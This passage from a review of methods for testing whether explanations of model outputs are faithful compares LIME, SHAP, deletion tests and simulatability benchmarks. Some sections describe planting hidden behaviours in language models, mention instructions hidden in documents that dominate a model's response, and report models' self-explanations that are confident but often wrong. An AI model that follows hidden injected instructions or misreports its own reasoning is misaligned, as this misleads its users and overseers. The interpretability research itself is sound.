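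The curves raise a more serious doubt about short explanations. On short film reviews with Llama, most methods began to beat random attributions only when π exceeded about 0.5, but people usually look at far fewer than half of the words. Huang and Chan suggest that the model may need a good deal of context before any word is useful, or that the methods may put the most important words in the wrong order. If the model needs that much context, a test at small K can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones, but if the order is wrong, the test can distinguish them and the explanations are bad.

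These metrics require access to the model's token vectors, so they can't be used on a model that accepts and returns only text. The comparison did not include LIME or SHAP, so it does not show whether those explainers would beat random attributions at smaller values of π.

### When the model answers from memory

All of these repairs assume that removing text deprives the model of information. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that this often isn't true of large language models, which makes deletion tests unreliable for them. Their paper is an opinion piece about models' explanations of their own answers. It cites other researchers' experiments, which found that models can still predict a review's sentiment without any of the words that express it, and can answer questions whose prompts lack the necessary information.

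Rezaee and colleagues met the same problem in the WikiBio experiment, where the model's memory acts like the second word in "Superb, moving". Either the context or the model's weights would be enough to produce the answer, but the evaluator can only remove the context. A low score could mean that the explanation included text the model didn't use, or that the model used the text but relied on memory once it was gone. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that an unchanged answer can count as evidence against the explanation, so the objection makes the result ambiguous but isn't a reason to ignore it.

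One way to remove knowledge from the weights is to make the model unlearn it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test by Tutek and colleagues that does this for chains of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. They train the model to unlearn a single step, then check whether its answer or its probabilities change. This gets closer to the source of the problem, but it requires changing the weights, so the edited model is again slightly different from the one that produced the original answer.

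Refusals distort scores in the opposite direction. If a prompt with missing words looks strange enough, the model may decline to answer or ask for the rest of the text. An evaluator who measures similarity to the original answer would then record a large change and attribute great influence to the removed words. Small changes can also have large effects. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a language model's output, and that the same prompt can produce different answers across runs.

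Defenders of deletion tests can accept much of this and still argue that, for one model and one way of removing text, the scores can show which of two explainers ranks features better. What the model has memorized limits how far deleting text can lower its confidence, but the limit is the same for every explainer tested on the same prompts. If the probability of an answer is 0.95 with the context and 0.80 without it, an explainer that finds the text responsible for most of the 0.15 drop should still beat one that doesn't. Evaluators would need more examples to detect the smaller difference between explainers, and repeated runs to average out the noise.

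The results from Edin and colleagues support this defence, since correcting for each model's limits left the rankings of explainers mostly unchanged. The main results from Hase and colleagues also support it. LIME beat Integrated Gradients in all 20 comparisons, which covered both comprehensiveness and sufficiency on five datasets, with and without training on masked text. The defence also applies to *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, which holds the model and the removal method fixed within each comparison.

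Rankings of explainers are less reliable when their scores are close. On SNLI, Hase and colleagues tested Anchors, which looks for a small set of words that keeps the label fixed. It had better sufficiency than LIME for the ordinary model (11.9 against 20.0 points, where lower is better), but worse sufficiency for the model trained on masked text (31.0 against 27.1). Refusals could also affect explainers unequally, because an explainer that selects words essential to a prompt's grammar would cause more refusals. An evaluator can check for this by counting refusals separately for each explainer and recomputing the ranking without the refused prompts.

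## Tests where the right explanation is known in advance

Deletion scores depend on how a model handles text with parts missing, so a bad score may be due to the model rather than the explainer. Some researchers avoid this problem by building a model that they know relies on certain features, then checking whether an explainer identifies those features. LIME and SHAP still send off-distribution inputs to the model while computing an explanation, but scoring the explanation doesn't require any.

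### Planting a rule in the training data

*Data Staining* (Sippy, Bansal and Weld, 2020) planted rules in a classifier by changing the labels in its training data. In the paper's illustration, every review about cotton candy gets a positive label. A classifier trained on these labels should call "This cotton candy ruined my day" positive, and a faithful explanation should point to "cotton" and "candy".

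1. Choose two words at random from the vocabulary of a set of reviews.
2. Find the training reviews that contain both words, and give them all whichever label is rarer among them.
3. Train a classifier on the changed data. Continue only if it follows the rule on at least 90% of the reviews that contain both words. The average was 95%.
4. Explain 50 test reviews whose labels the rule changes, and measure recall, the share of the two planted words that appear in the explainer's top K. Since there are two words to find, recall can't exceed 0.5 at K = 1.

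Sippy and colleagues did this five times for each combination of three datasets (reviews of films, phones and books) and five types of classifier. The classifiers used only which words a review contained, not their order, and none was a language model. The explainers were LIME, SHAP and a greedy method that looks for the words whose removal changes the output most.

The greedy method was usually the best, or among the best, on random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks. LIME and SHAP beat it on single decision trees, and the three methods did about equally well on logistic regression. Sippy and colleagues call the greedy method's success surprising because the method ignores interactions, while the planted rule requires two words together.

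The form of the rule may explain this result. Suppose a classifier adds 0.6 to the probability of "positive" when a review contains both "cotton" and "candy", and 0.4 when it contains "sweet". For a review with all three words, removing one word at a time gives scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, because the 0.6 is split equally between the two planted words. At K = 2, removal selects both planted words, for a recall of 1. Shapley values select "sweet" and one planted word, for a recall of 0.5. Both explanations are correct by their own definitions, and "sweet" did influence the classifier, but recall in this test counts only the planted words.

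If either planted word were enough on its own, removing one word at a time would give both a score of 0, as in "Superb, moving", and the explainers might rank differently. Sippy and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may suit the greedy method better than other kinds of data would.

Words that usually occur together cause another problem. If "candy" nearly always follows "cotton" in the training data, the classifier can learn the rule from "cotton" alone, and an explainer that correctly reports only "cotton" loses half its score. Sippy and colleagues average over several random word pairs so that an unlucky pair doesn't favour one explainer. But averaging can't show which word the classifier used. If a classifier uses the planted word half the time and an interchangeable word the other half, a perfect explainer and one that picks between the two at random will both report the planted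 word half the time.

This was probably not a serious problem for the simpler classifiers. Logistic regression and decision trees show which words they rely on, and the planted words always ranked highest in both.

### Models that are sums of known parts

Data Staining checks which words an explainer finds, but not whether their attributions have the right size. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested the sizes using models that add up separate terms, such as

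F(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂, x₃)

The value of each term is its exact contribution to the output. If a term depends on several features, its value is compared with the sum of the explainer's attributions for those features. The error is the cosine distance between the true contributions and the explainer's. It is 0 if the signs and proportions are right, 1 if the two lists are unrelated, and 2 if the proportions are right but every sign is wrong.

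These are the average distances for models of house prices (Boston), criminal defendants (COMPAS), credit applications (FICO) and handwritten digits (MNIST):

| Dataset | Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Sum of smooth curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston | Sum of neural networks | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | Sum of smooth curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | Sum of neural networks | 0.062 | 0.001 |
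| FICO | Sum of smooth curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO | Sum of neural networks | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| MNIST | Convolutional neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

An explanation can predict the model's output perfectly and still credit the wrong features. If two features contribute 0.3 and 0.7 and an explainer reports 0.7 and 0.3, both pairs add up to 1, but the cosine distance is 0.28. Carmichael and Scheirer measured how closely an explainer's predictive accuracy tracked its faithfulness, and found correlations from 0.20 to 1.00 for the seven models in the table. Accuracy was therefore sometimes a good guide to faithfulness and sometimes a poor one. (They call an accurate explainer "plausible", which is not how the word is used here.)

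SHAP has a built-in advantage in this test. When a model is a sum of terms, Shapley values divide each term's effect among that term's own features, and the shares add up to the difference between the term's value and its average. Carmichael and Scheirer add the true average back before comparing, so exact Shapley values would have no error on any of these models, however complicated the interactions within a term. SHAP's errors must come from its approximations, while LIME's also reflect a different definition of influence.

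In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021), Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 random formulas. Every explainer's error grew with the number of features and the size and number of the interactions. LIME's averages make it look more accurate than it was, because it produced explanations for only 39% of the formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP, and the large formulas it could explain tended to be simple.

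One of the Boston models used a variable calculated from the proportion of Black residents in each town. SHAP closely reproduced how this variable affected the predicted price, but LIME recovered only its average contribution. Someone using LIME to check the model for racial bias could have missed how the prediction changed from one town to another.

### Planting behaviour in large language models

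Neither of these tests involved a large language model. In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) planted behaviours in GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, then tried to recover rules that describe a model's behaviour across thousands of prompts, rather than attributions for a single output.

Each model wrote explanations of between 4,179 and 10,544 topics related to climate, health and gender equality. The features were the same model's ratings of each topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common, positive or interdisciplinary it was. The numerical outputs included each text's length, reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity, and three scores from a language model judge.

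Sovrano planted the behaviours by adding instructions to the prompt when a topic's ratings met certain conditions. There were three sets of conditions:

- The simplest asked for a single sentence if the topic's rating for commonness was 4 or lower, and for several paragraphs otherwise.
- The second asked for several paragraphs if commonness was at most 2 and positivity at least 3. If positivity was at least 4, it also asked for a subjective, negative slant.
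- The third added convoluted language to the second if the interdisciplinarity rating was 1, 3 or 5.

Pairing the conditions with the output measures they should affect gave 14 rules to find. As a baseline, Sovrano used RuleFit, which builds decision trees, turns their branches into if-then rules and selects among them with Lasso. His own method, RuleSHAP, first computes SHAP values across all the topics. It then steers the trees towards features with large SHAP values and lowers the Lasso penalty for rules that use them. RuleSHAP can't create a topic to match every combination of ratings, so it replaces each perturbation with the most similar real topic.

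The main score, MRR@1, is the share of planted rules for which the method's top-ranked rule is an exact match. These are averages over the five language models:

| Method | One property | Several properties together | With separated values (1, 3 or 5) | All 14 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RuleFit | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

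RuleSHAP's advantage nearly disappears under Sovrano's more lenient score, which measures whether the top-ranked rule picks out the right topics, even if its conditions differ from the planted ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the median was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit, though RuleFit's top rules less often had exactly the planted form. Both methods returned more than 1,500 rules per model on average, so a reader depends heavily on the ranking.

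The design also makes the task easier than finding a behaviour that a language model learned in training. An ordinary program checks the ratings and adds the instruction, so the language model only has to follow a request for a short answer and never has to recognize that a topic is uncommon. RuleSHAP therefore has to reconstruct the program's conditions from the same 11 ratings that the program used. A behaviour learned in training might depend on a property that nobody thought to rate.

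### From planted rules to natural behaviour

Sovrano also ran RuleSHAP on the models without planting anything. Among other things, it found that GPT-4o wrote longer but simpler texts about common topics. For the smaller Llama model, the main rules predicted the direction of the effect on new topics 97% of the time. These patterns seem real, but they are correlations. Common topics may get longer texts because there is more to say about them, and the experiment didn't vary how common a topic was while holding its other properties fixed.

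Sovrano also took 173 topics for which a rule predicted subjective writing and told Llama to be objective. Average subjectivity fell from 0.53 to 0.15. This shows that a rule can help people decide where to intervene, but it is weak evidence that the rule is right, because the same instruction would probably make most subjective texts more objective.

Planted rules are also stronger and simpler than most natural behaviour. Two words decide the label in Data Staining, whereas SPEX found many influential words and groups of words in long film reviews. An explainer that finds one dominant cause may still do badly when the output depends on many weak ones.

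However, some natural faults resemble planted rules. The newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" had learned a simple shortcut without anyone planting it. An instruction hidden in a document can also dominate a response, and ContextCite usually ranked such instructions first. Success on planted rules is therefore most likely to carry over to finding shortcuts and hidden instructions.

Carmichael and Scheirer argue that an explainer that does badly on their simple sums shouldn't be expected to do well on ordinary neural networks, which contain more and larger interactions. This is convincing for errors that grow with interactions, but less convincing for the ranking of explainers in Data Staining, which could depend on whether the rule requires both words or either one. An evaluator could test this by planting both kinds of rule, as well as rules that spread a small effect over many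 words.

### Human highlights as the right answer

An easier way to get an answer key is to ask people which words justify the label. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used this standard to test a version of LIME that avoids broken sentences when explaining a BERT classifier's output.

1. It chooses 20 masks, each marking some words to keep and others to replace.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fills the gaps in each masked text with fluent alternatives and leaves the kept words unchanged. Half of the new texts should preserve the classifier's label ("neutral infill"), and the other half should push it towards a different one ("boundary infill").
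3. The classifier scores the new texts, and a weighted linear regression turns the scores into attributions. Texts count for more if they share more words with the original and are closer to it in meaning.

Each mask produces exactly one text, unlike in LLiMe, an earlier method in which a language model paraphrases the whole sentence. A paraphrase can change the vocabulary, grammar and tone at once, which makes it hard to trace a change in the output to any one word.

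Mihaila and colleagues tested 50 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2 (sentiment), HateXplain (hateful or offensive posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences). They scored each explainer by ROC-AUC, the same measure as the AUROC in the RoPE-LIME test, so 0.5 is chance:

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
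| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM leads in every column, but LIME's scores are suspicious. LIME's 0.255 on CoLA means that it usually ranked the words people marked below the ones they didn't. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745, by far the best result on that dataset. Mihaila and colleagues blame the broken sentences that LIME creates, but random noise should give a score near 0.5.

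A sign error would fit the pattern better. Suppose the software computed attributions for the same class, such as "grammatical", regardless of the classifier's prediction. The ranking would then be backwards for all the CoLA sentences, since the classifier labeled them all ungrammatical. On SST-2, which has equal numbers of positive and negative texts, it would be backwards for about half, and the average would be near 0.5. Recomputing the scores with attributions for the predicted class would show whether this happened.

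Even without such an error, the comparison would measure plausibility. Suppose a classifier labels a ten-word post using only the header words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". People asked to justify the label might instead mark two words about religion. A faithful explanation ranks the three header words first and gives the other seven an attribution of 0. Measured against the words people marked, its ROC-AUC is 0.31 if ties count as half. An explainer that picked the two religious words without using the classifier would score 1.

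Mihaila and colleagues tested only texts that the classifier had labeled correctly, so they could compare the explanations with valid reasoning. But a classifier can choose the correct label for a bad reason, as the newsgroup classifier did. Comparing explainers on the same classifier doesn't solve this either, because an explainer can gain an advantage by favouring words that look important to people.

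LIME-LLM may do this to some extent. It is more likely to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and Claude then replaces them with words chosen to change the label. If "superb" and "plot" are both masked, "superb" can get credit for a change that the replacement for "plot" caused. Mihaila and colleagues also tuned the prompts using words highlighted by people and by Claude. These choices could make explanations look more human without making them more faithful.

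The choice of language model also changes the explanations, even though the classifier stays the same. On HateXplain, the score was 0.627 with Claude, 0.550 with GPT-4.1 and 0.659 with Gemini 3 Flash. The three HateXplain annotators also agreed only partly on the right answer, with an agreement of 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One could test whether fluent replacements make explanations more faithful by running LIME-LLM on a classifier with a planted rule and checking whether it finds the planted words even when they look unimportant.

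### Measuring faithfulness before plausibility

*Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (2026), by researchers from McMaster University and Birmingham City University, examines both qualities. They used PartitionSHAP, Integrated Gradients and GPT-4o to explain a BERT-based classifier that judges whether medical studies are methodologically rigorous. GPT-4o could mask tokens to test how the classifier responded.

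GPT-4o first masked each token separately, then tried 10 to 30 combinations in each of ten rounds, and finally wrote an attribution for each token. In one version it saw only the tokens' positions, while in the other it also saw the tokens themselves and the criteria human reviewers use to judge rigor.

The researchers measured faithfulness on 200 studies with a form of AOPC. An explainer scores higher if masking tokens with positive attributions lowers the probability of "rigorous", and if masking tokens with negative attributions raises it.

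| Explainer | All tokens | Positive attributions | Negative attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartitionSHAP | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, with tokens and criteria | 0.029 | 0.049 | −0.021 |

GPT-4o did badly even though it had plenty of information. It was given the result of masking each token alone, so it could have produced a leave-one-out explanation by copying the resulting changes in the output. By comparison, PartitionSHAP needed only 86 perturbations for a text of 512 tokens. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so newer models might use the same results better.

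The negative scores in the last column suggest that GPT-4o's attributions were close to random. The classifier gives an empty input only an 11.7% probability of being rigorous, so masking probably tends to lower that probability whichever tokens it removes. Random attributions would then score above zero for "positive" tokens and below zero for "negative" ones, even with all the signs reversed. The researchers reversed the signs and found the same pattern.

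To judge plausibility, they informally compared the most important tokens with the reviewers' criteria, without computing a score. PartitionSHAP and Integrated Gradients highlighted sensible terms such as "randomized", "blind" and "cohort". Contrary to the criteria and the other two explainers, both versions of GPT-4o treated "pilot" as evidence of rigor, and seeing the criteria didn't prevent this mistake.

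The researchers acknowledge that AOPC can't establish the true reasons for the classifier's outputs, but the faithfulness scores help interpret the word lists. Because PartitionSHAP did much better than GPT-4o on the deletion test, the sensible words it highlighted are some evidence that the classifier uses sensible criteria. If PartitionSHAP had counted "pilot" as evidence of rigor, and masking the word had lowered the probability, the mismatch with the criteria would have suggested a fault in the classifier.

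## Whether explanations help anyone predict the model

An explanation can pass a deletion test or identify a planted word without helping a reader predict what the model will do. Simulatability tests measure whether explanations help with this prediction. A person or another language model sees some explanations and then guesses the explained model's outputs. A guess counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even if that output is wrong.

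In forward simulation, the predictor gets an input and an explanation and guesses the output. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then guesses what the model would do if the input changed. Both versions need a no-explanation control, in which the same predictor gets everything except the explanation:

gain = score with explanations − score without them

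Without the control, a high score may only reflect what the predictor already knew. Most people could guess that a sentiment classifier will call "Superb, moving" positive.

In forward simulation, the explanation can also easily give away the label. If the explanation of a test input lists "superb" as strong evidence for "positive", the predictor can simply copy that label. Counterfactual simulation makes this harder, but it requires information that attributions may not contain. For example, the reviews "Superb, moving" and "Not bad" have identical Shapley values, so a predictor can't learn from those values that deleting a word changes the output only for the second review.

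Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) was an early study with human predictors, and LIME was one of the methods it tested. In *ALMANACS* (2023), Mills, Su and colleagues describe that study's evidence on attribution methods as mixed to weak. They built a benchmark in which a language model makes the predictions, because human studies are slow and expensive.

### ALMANACS

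The benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, including moral dilemmas, hiring decisions, harmful requests and sycophancy. Each topic has 15 templates, which are short scenarios with five gaps, and each gap has 15 possible phrases. None of the questions has an objectively correct answer, so a predictor can't predict the model's answers just by working out the right ones.

The training questions use only some of the phrases. The test questions combine these in new ways and add phrases that never appear in training. If all the phrases were familiar, a predictor could copy the answers to similar training questions, and Mills and colleagues wanted to reward explanations that capture something general about the model.

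They explained two small open models, flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl (3 billion parameters) and vicuna-7b-v1.3 (7 billion). The predictor was GPT-4. For each test question, it saw the ten most similar training questions from the same template, along with the model's probability of answering "yes" to each. It also saw one of four kinds of explanation for those ten questions, but never an explanation for the test question itself:

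- Counterfactual: the most similar training question for which the probability of "yes" differed by more than 0.2.
- Rationale: the explained model's own step-by-step account of its answer.
- Attention: the 25 tokens with the largest attention weights in the final layer.
- Integrated Gradients: the 25 tokens with the largest attributions by absolute value.

LIME and SHAP were not among the methods tested. The score was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probability of "yes", y, and the predicted probability, p:

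y · log(y/p) + (1 − y) · log((1 − y)/(1 − p))

A perfect prediction scores 0. With natural logarithms, predicting 0.6 when the model's probability is 0.8 scores about 0.09. These are the averages over all 12 topics, where lower is better:

| Prediction based on | flan-alpaca | vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Average training answer, no GPT-4 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression, no GPT-4 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
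| GPT-4, no explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with counterfactuals | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with rationales | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 with attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No method reliably beat the control, but some effects on individual topics were larger than the averages suggest, in both directions. For flan-alpaca's answers about sycophancy, counterfactuals improved the score from 0.19 to 0.15, while attention worsened it to 0.22. Vicuna's rationales made GPT-4 much worse on situational awareness, with a score of 0.27 against 0.12 for the control. This topic accounts for most of the rationales' poor average.

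To check whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all, Mills and colleagues replaced the model being explained with an artificial one that gives each of the five phrases a score and adds the scores with fixed weights. GPT-4 scored 0.54 without an explanation. A vague description of which gaps mattered most, and in which direction, improved this to 0.30, and the actual weights improved it to 0.16. GPT-4 could therefore use a good explanation. But it had much more room to improve on this model than on the real ones, because its score without an explanation was worse than the 0.41 from always predicting the average answer.

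Mills and colleagues also gave 375 of the questions about flan-alpaca, from five topics, to ten people who each worked for 40 hours. Overall, no method clearly beat the control for people either. On hiring decisions, rationales and lists of important tokens helped people but not GPT-4, whose score without explanations was already 0.02, leaving it almost no room to improve. GPT-4 also predicted better than the people did on nearly every topic, so a test with GPT-4 is more likely to miss an explanation's benefit to people than to show a benefit that people don't get.

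### Predictors that answer the question themselves

ALMANACS avoids questions with correct answers, but many tests of explanations use classifiers whose task a modern language model can do unaided. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They asked four language models, with up to about 15 billion parameters, to predict the outputs of six text classifiers for tasks such as identifying a person's occupation, the sentiment of a film review or the emotion in a comment.

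If a classifier is right 90% of the time, someone trying to predict its outputs can score 90% by ignoring the explanations and giving the correct label. Poché and colleagues therefore chose test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, and this strategy would score only 50%. Yet on several datasets, a predictor that saw only the task description and class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, scored above 70%.

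A score of 0.7 means that the predictor reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The classifier got half of the texts wrong, so matching all of its correct outputs would contribute only 0.5, and the other 0.2 would have to come from matching its mistakes. The classifier's errors are a better test than its correct answers, but a predictor can still predict many of them without learning anything about that classifier, because some texts probably mislead both models in the same way.

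The study used LIME to represent attribution methods. The predictor saw labeled examples with LIME's word attributions, then predicted the model's outputs on new texts without attributions. With Qwen-3.5-9B as the predictor, LIME beat the matching control by a statistically significant margin, but the gain was small compared with the variation between datasets and runs. Two of the other three predictors gave similar results, but with Llama-3.1-8B the control beat LIME.

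These results may mean that the attributions contain little the predictor didn't already know, or that the predictor ignores them because classifying the text is easier. Poché and colleagues favour the second interpretation but don't claim to have proved it. Predictions changed little between prompts, and on IMDB film reviews they matched the correct labels nearly 100% of the time with every kind of prompt. Telling the predictor explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered the scores.

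Explanations helped most on GoEmotions, where the classes include near-synonyms such as anger and annoyance. The classifier does poorly there, with an F1 score of 0.541, and a predictor can't easily guess how it separates similar classes. An explainer's measured usefulness can therefore depend more on the difficulty of the task than on the quality of its attributions.

### Explanations that give the answer away

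*ConSim*, an earlier benchmark that Poché and colleagues extend, hides the class names to stop the predictor from doing the classification itself. The predictor sees labels such as "Class_0" and has to work out what each one means from the examples and explanations.

They showed that it creates a different problem by testing an explanation that contains only the original name of the predicted class. If the classifier labels a biography "surgeon", the explanation is "surgeon". This reveals that Class_0 means surgeon but gives no information about how the classifier reached its decision. Yet this explanation beat every concept-based method in the study. Those methods explain a classifier through human-readable themes found in its internal computations.

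Attributions could leak the label names in the same way. If "superb" and "moving" are the top words for Class_1, a predictor will guess that Class_1 means positive and can then classify the remaining reviews itself. Even if the attributions are faithful, the gain comes from the ordinary meanings of the two words. Poché and colleagues recommend including a baseline that reveals only the label names. If an explainer scores below this baseline, the test has not shown that its explanations contain anything more useful than those names.

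A similar problem affects the most direct test of a black-box explainer on generative models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, turned MExGen's attributions into sentences and compared them with explanations the models wrote themselves. They used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, each pair about the same passage, and some of the questions have no answer. GPT-5-mini saw the first question and the explained model's answer to it, then predicted that model's answer to the second question, with or without an explanation of the first answer.

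In the main experiment, each attribution explanation named only the highest-ranked feature. It quoted either the top sentence, the top token or both. A further version had GPT-4o mini rewrite the same evidence more fluently. The models' own explanations were of two kinds, a justification written after the answer and a chain of thought written before it. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points:

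| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and its top token | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Fluent rewrite | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence gave a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for MExGen's top sentence. Hong and Roth take this as evidence that the attribution carries useful information about the model. But the prompts they print for GPT-5-mini don't include the passage, although their formal description of the task does. So a quoted sentence may help because it contains the answer to the second question.

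In one of their examples, the first question is who patented an engine in 1805. According to the top sentence, Arthur Woolf did so, after inventing a method to reduce heating and cooling in 1804. If the second question were when he invented the method, GPT-5-mini could copy "1804" from the quotation. The fluent rewrite leaves out the method and its date, and the top token is just "Arthur". Such copying would explain why full quotations did so much better than rewrites of the same evidence.

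The random sentences don't rule this out, because the two questions often concern closely related facts. SQuAD's unanswerable questions are written to resemble answerable ones, so the sentence that answers the first question may also show that the second has no answer. Giving the predictor the passage in both conditions would be a simple fix, because any remaining gain would have to come from learning which part the model used.

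Another of their experiments suggests that chains of thought also help mainly by providing information about the passage. Llama's chains of thought improved predictions of the other two models by 18.2 points on average, about 90% of the 20.3-point improvement from those models' own chains of thought.

The results also depend on the predictor. When DeepSeek-R1 predicted Llama's answers, the gain from the top sentence was only 3.9 points, though the gain from chains of thought was still 17.9. Hong and Roth then trained a smaller model to imitate each explained model, with or without its explanations as extra training material. Again, only chains of thought consistently helped.

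### Weak and strong predictors

The studies so far use questions written for a test. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead used a four-step system called CHIVE to look for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and measure what caused it.

1. It runs the explained model 30 times on each prompt.
2. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
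3. An agent based on Opus edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, reruns the model after each edit and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A judge checks whether these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B incorrectly described the output range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30, though the arithmetic was the same. The original names had apparently led Gemma to treat "max" as the highest possible output.

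An experiment can become a test question that asks whether a given edit would substantially change the behaviour. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points. Even the edits that had little effect are plausible candidates, because the agent thought they were worth trying.

Karvonen and colleagues used 1,294 such questions about Gemma to test three tools that translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into readable descriptions. These tools are not black-box explainers. The predictor saw the conversation and could call one tool up to five times. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance:

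| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors. Their outputs often included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues found that the natural-language autoencoder produced an explicit causal statement in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

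The tools changed Opus's answers, mostly towards "no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on those that had none. The tool would therefore have looked useful in a test made up mostly of edits without an effect.

Karvonen and colleagues did not allow tools to change the prompt, because such a tool could run the experiment instead of predicting its result. This rule excludes LIME, SHAP and every other perturbation method. The same problem complicates testing these methods, because asking a predictor about the deletion of "superb" would only test whether it could read the leave-one-out score. A harder test would be to ask about an edit the explainer never tried, such as replacing "superb" with "adequate".

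In a separate experiment, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B were trained to explain their own behaviour, with CHIVE's findings as examples. Five other models, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, then answered the test questions with and without these explanations. Explanations written before this training helped none of the five. Those written after it helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate.

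Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to explanations that were confident and specific but often wrong. A weak predictor does poorly from the conversation alone, so it can gain from an explanation that is right only some of the time. A strong predictor already gets most answers right, so it loses more correct answers than it gains by following the same explanation. Averaging over all five predictors would hide this difference.

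Karvonen and colleagues also cite a more favourable result. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026) found that models' self-explanations did help predict their behaviour. That study used classification decisions based on structured tables, whereas CHIVE looks for unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations. How much an explanation helps may therefore depend on the kind of decision as well as on the predictor.

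### High ratings without better decisions

Explanations can also be rated highly without being useful. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of SHAP values for a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. The forecasting model was XGBoost, not a language model. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations. In an earlier study, explanations by the same two models received average quality ratings of 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5.

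The same two language models then acted as readers in five experiments covering 60 weeks of forecasts. In every comparison below, they saw the SHAP values in both conditions, so the results show what the written account adds to the numbers:

| Task | Accuracy without account | Accuracy with account |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, with a placebo test | 45.0% | 47.9% |
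| Predict the effect of changing three features | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognize a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant. In the placebo test, readers who saw an account of a different week were 45.8% accurate, close to the 47.9% with the right account. Average confidence, out of 5, was 3.81 with no account, 3.90 with the wrong account and 3.95 with the right one. The increase over no account was statistically significant for the right account and narrowly missed the usual threshold for the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that fluent text raised readers' confidence regardless of its content.

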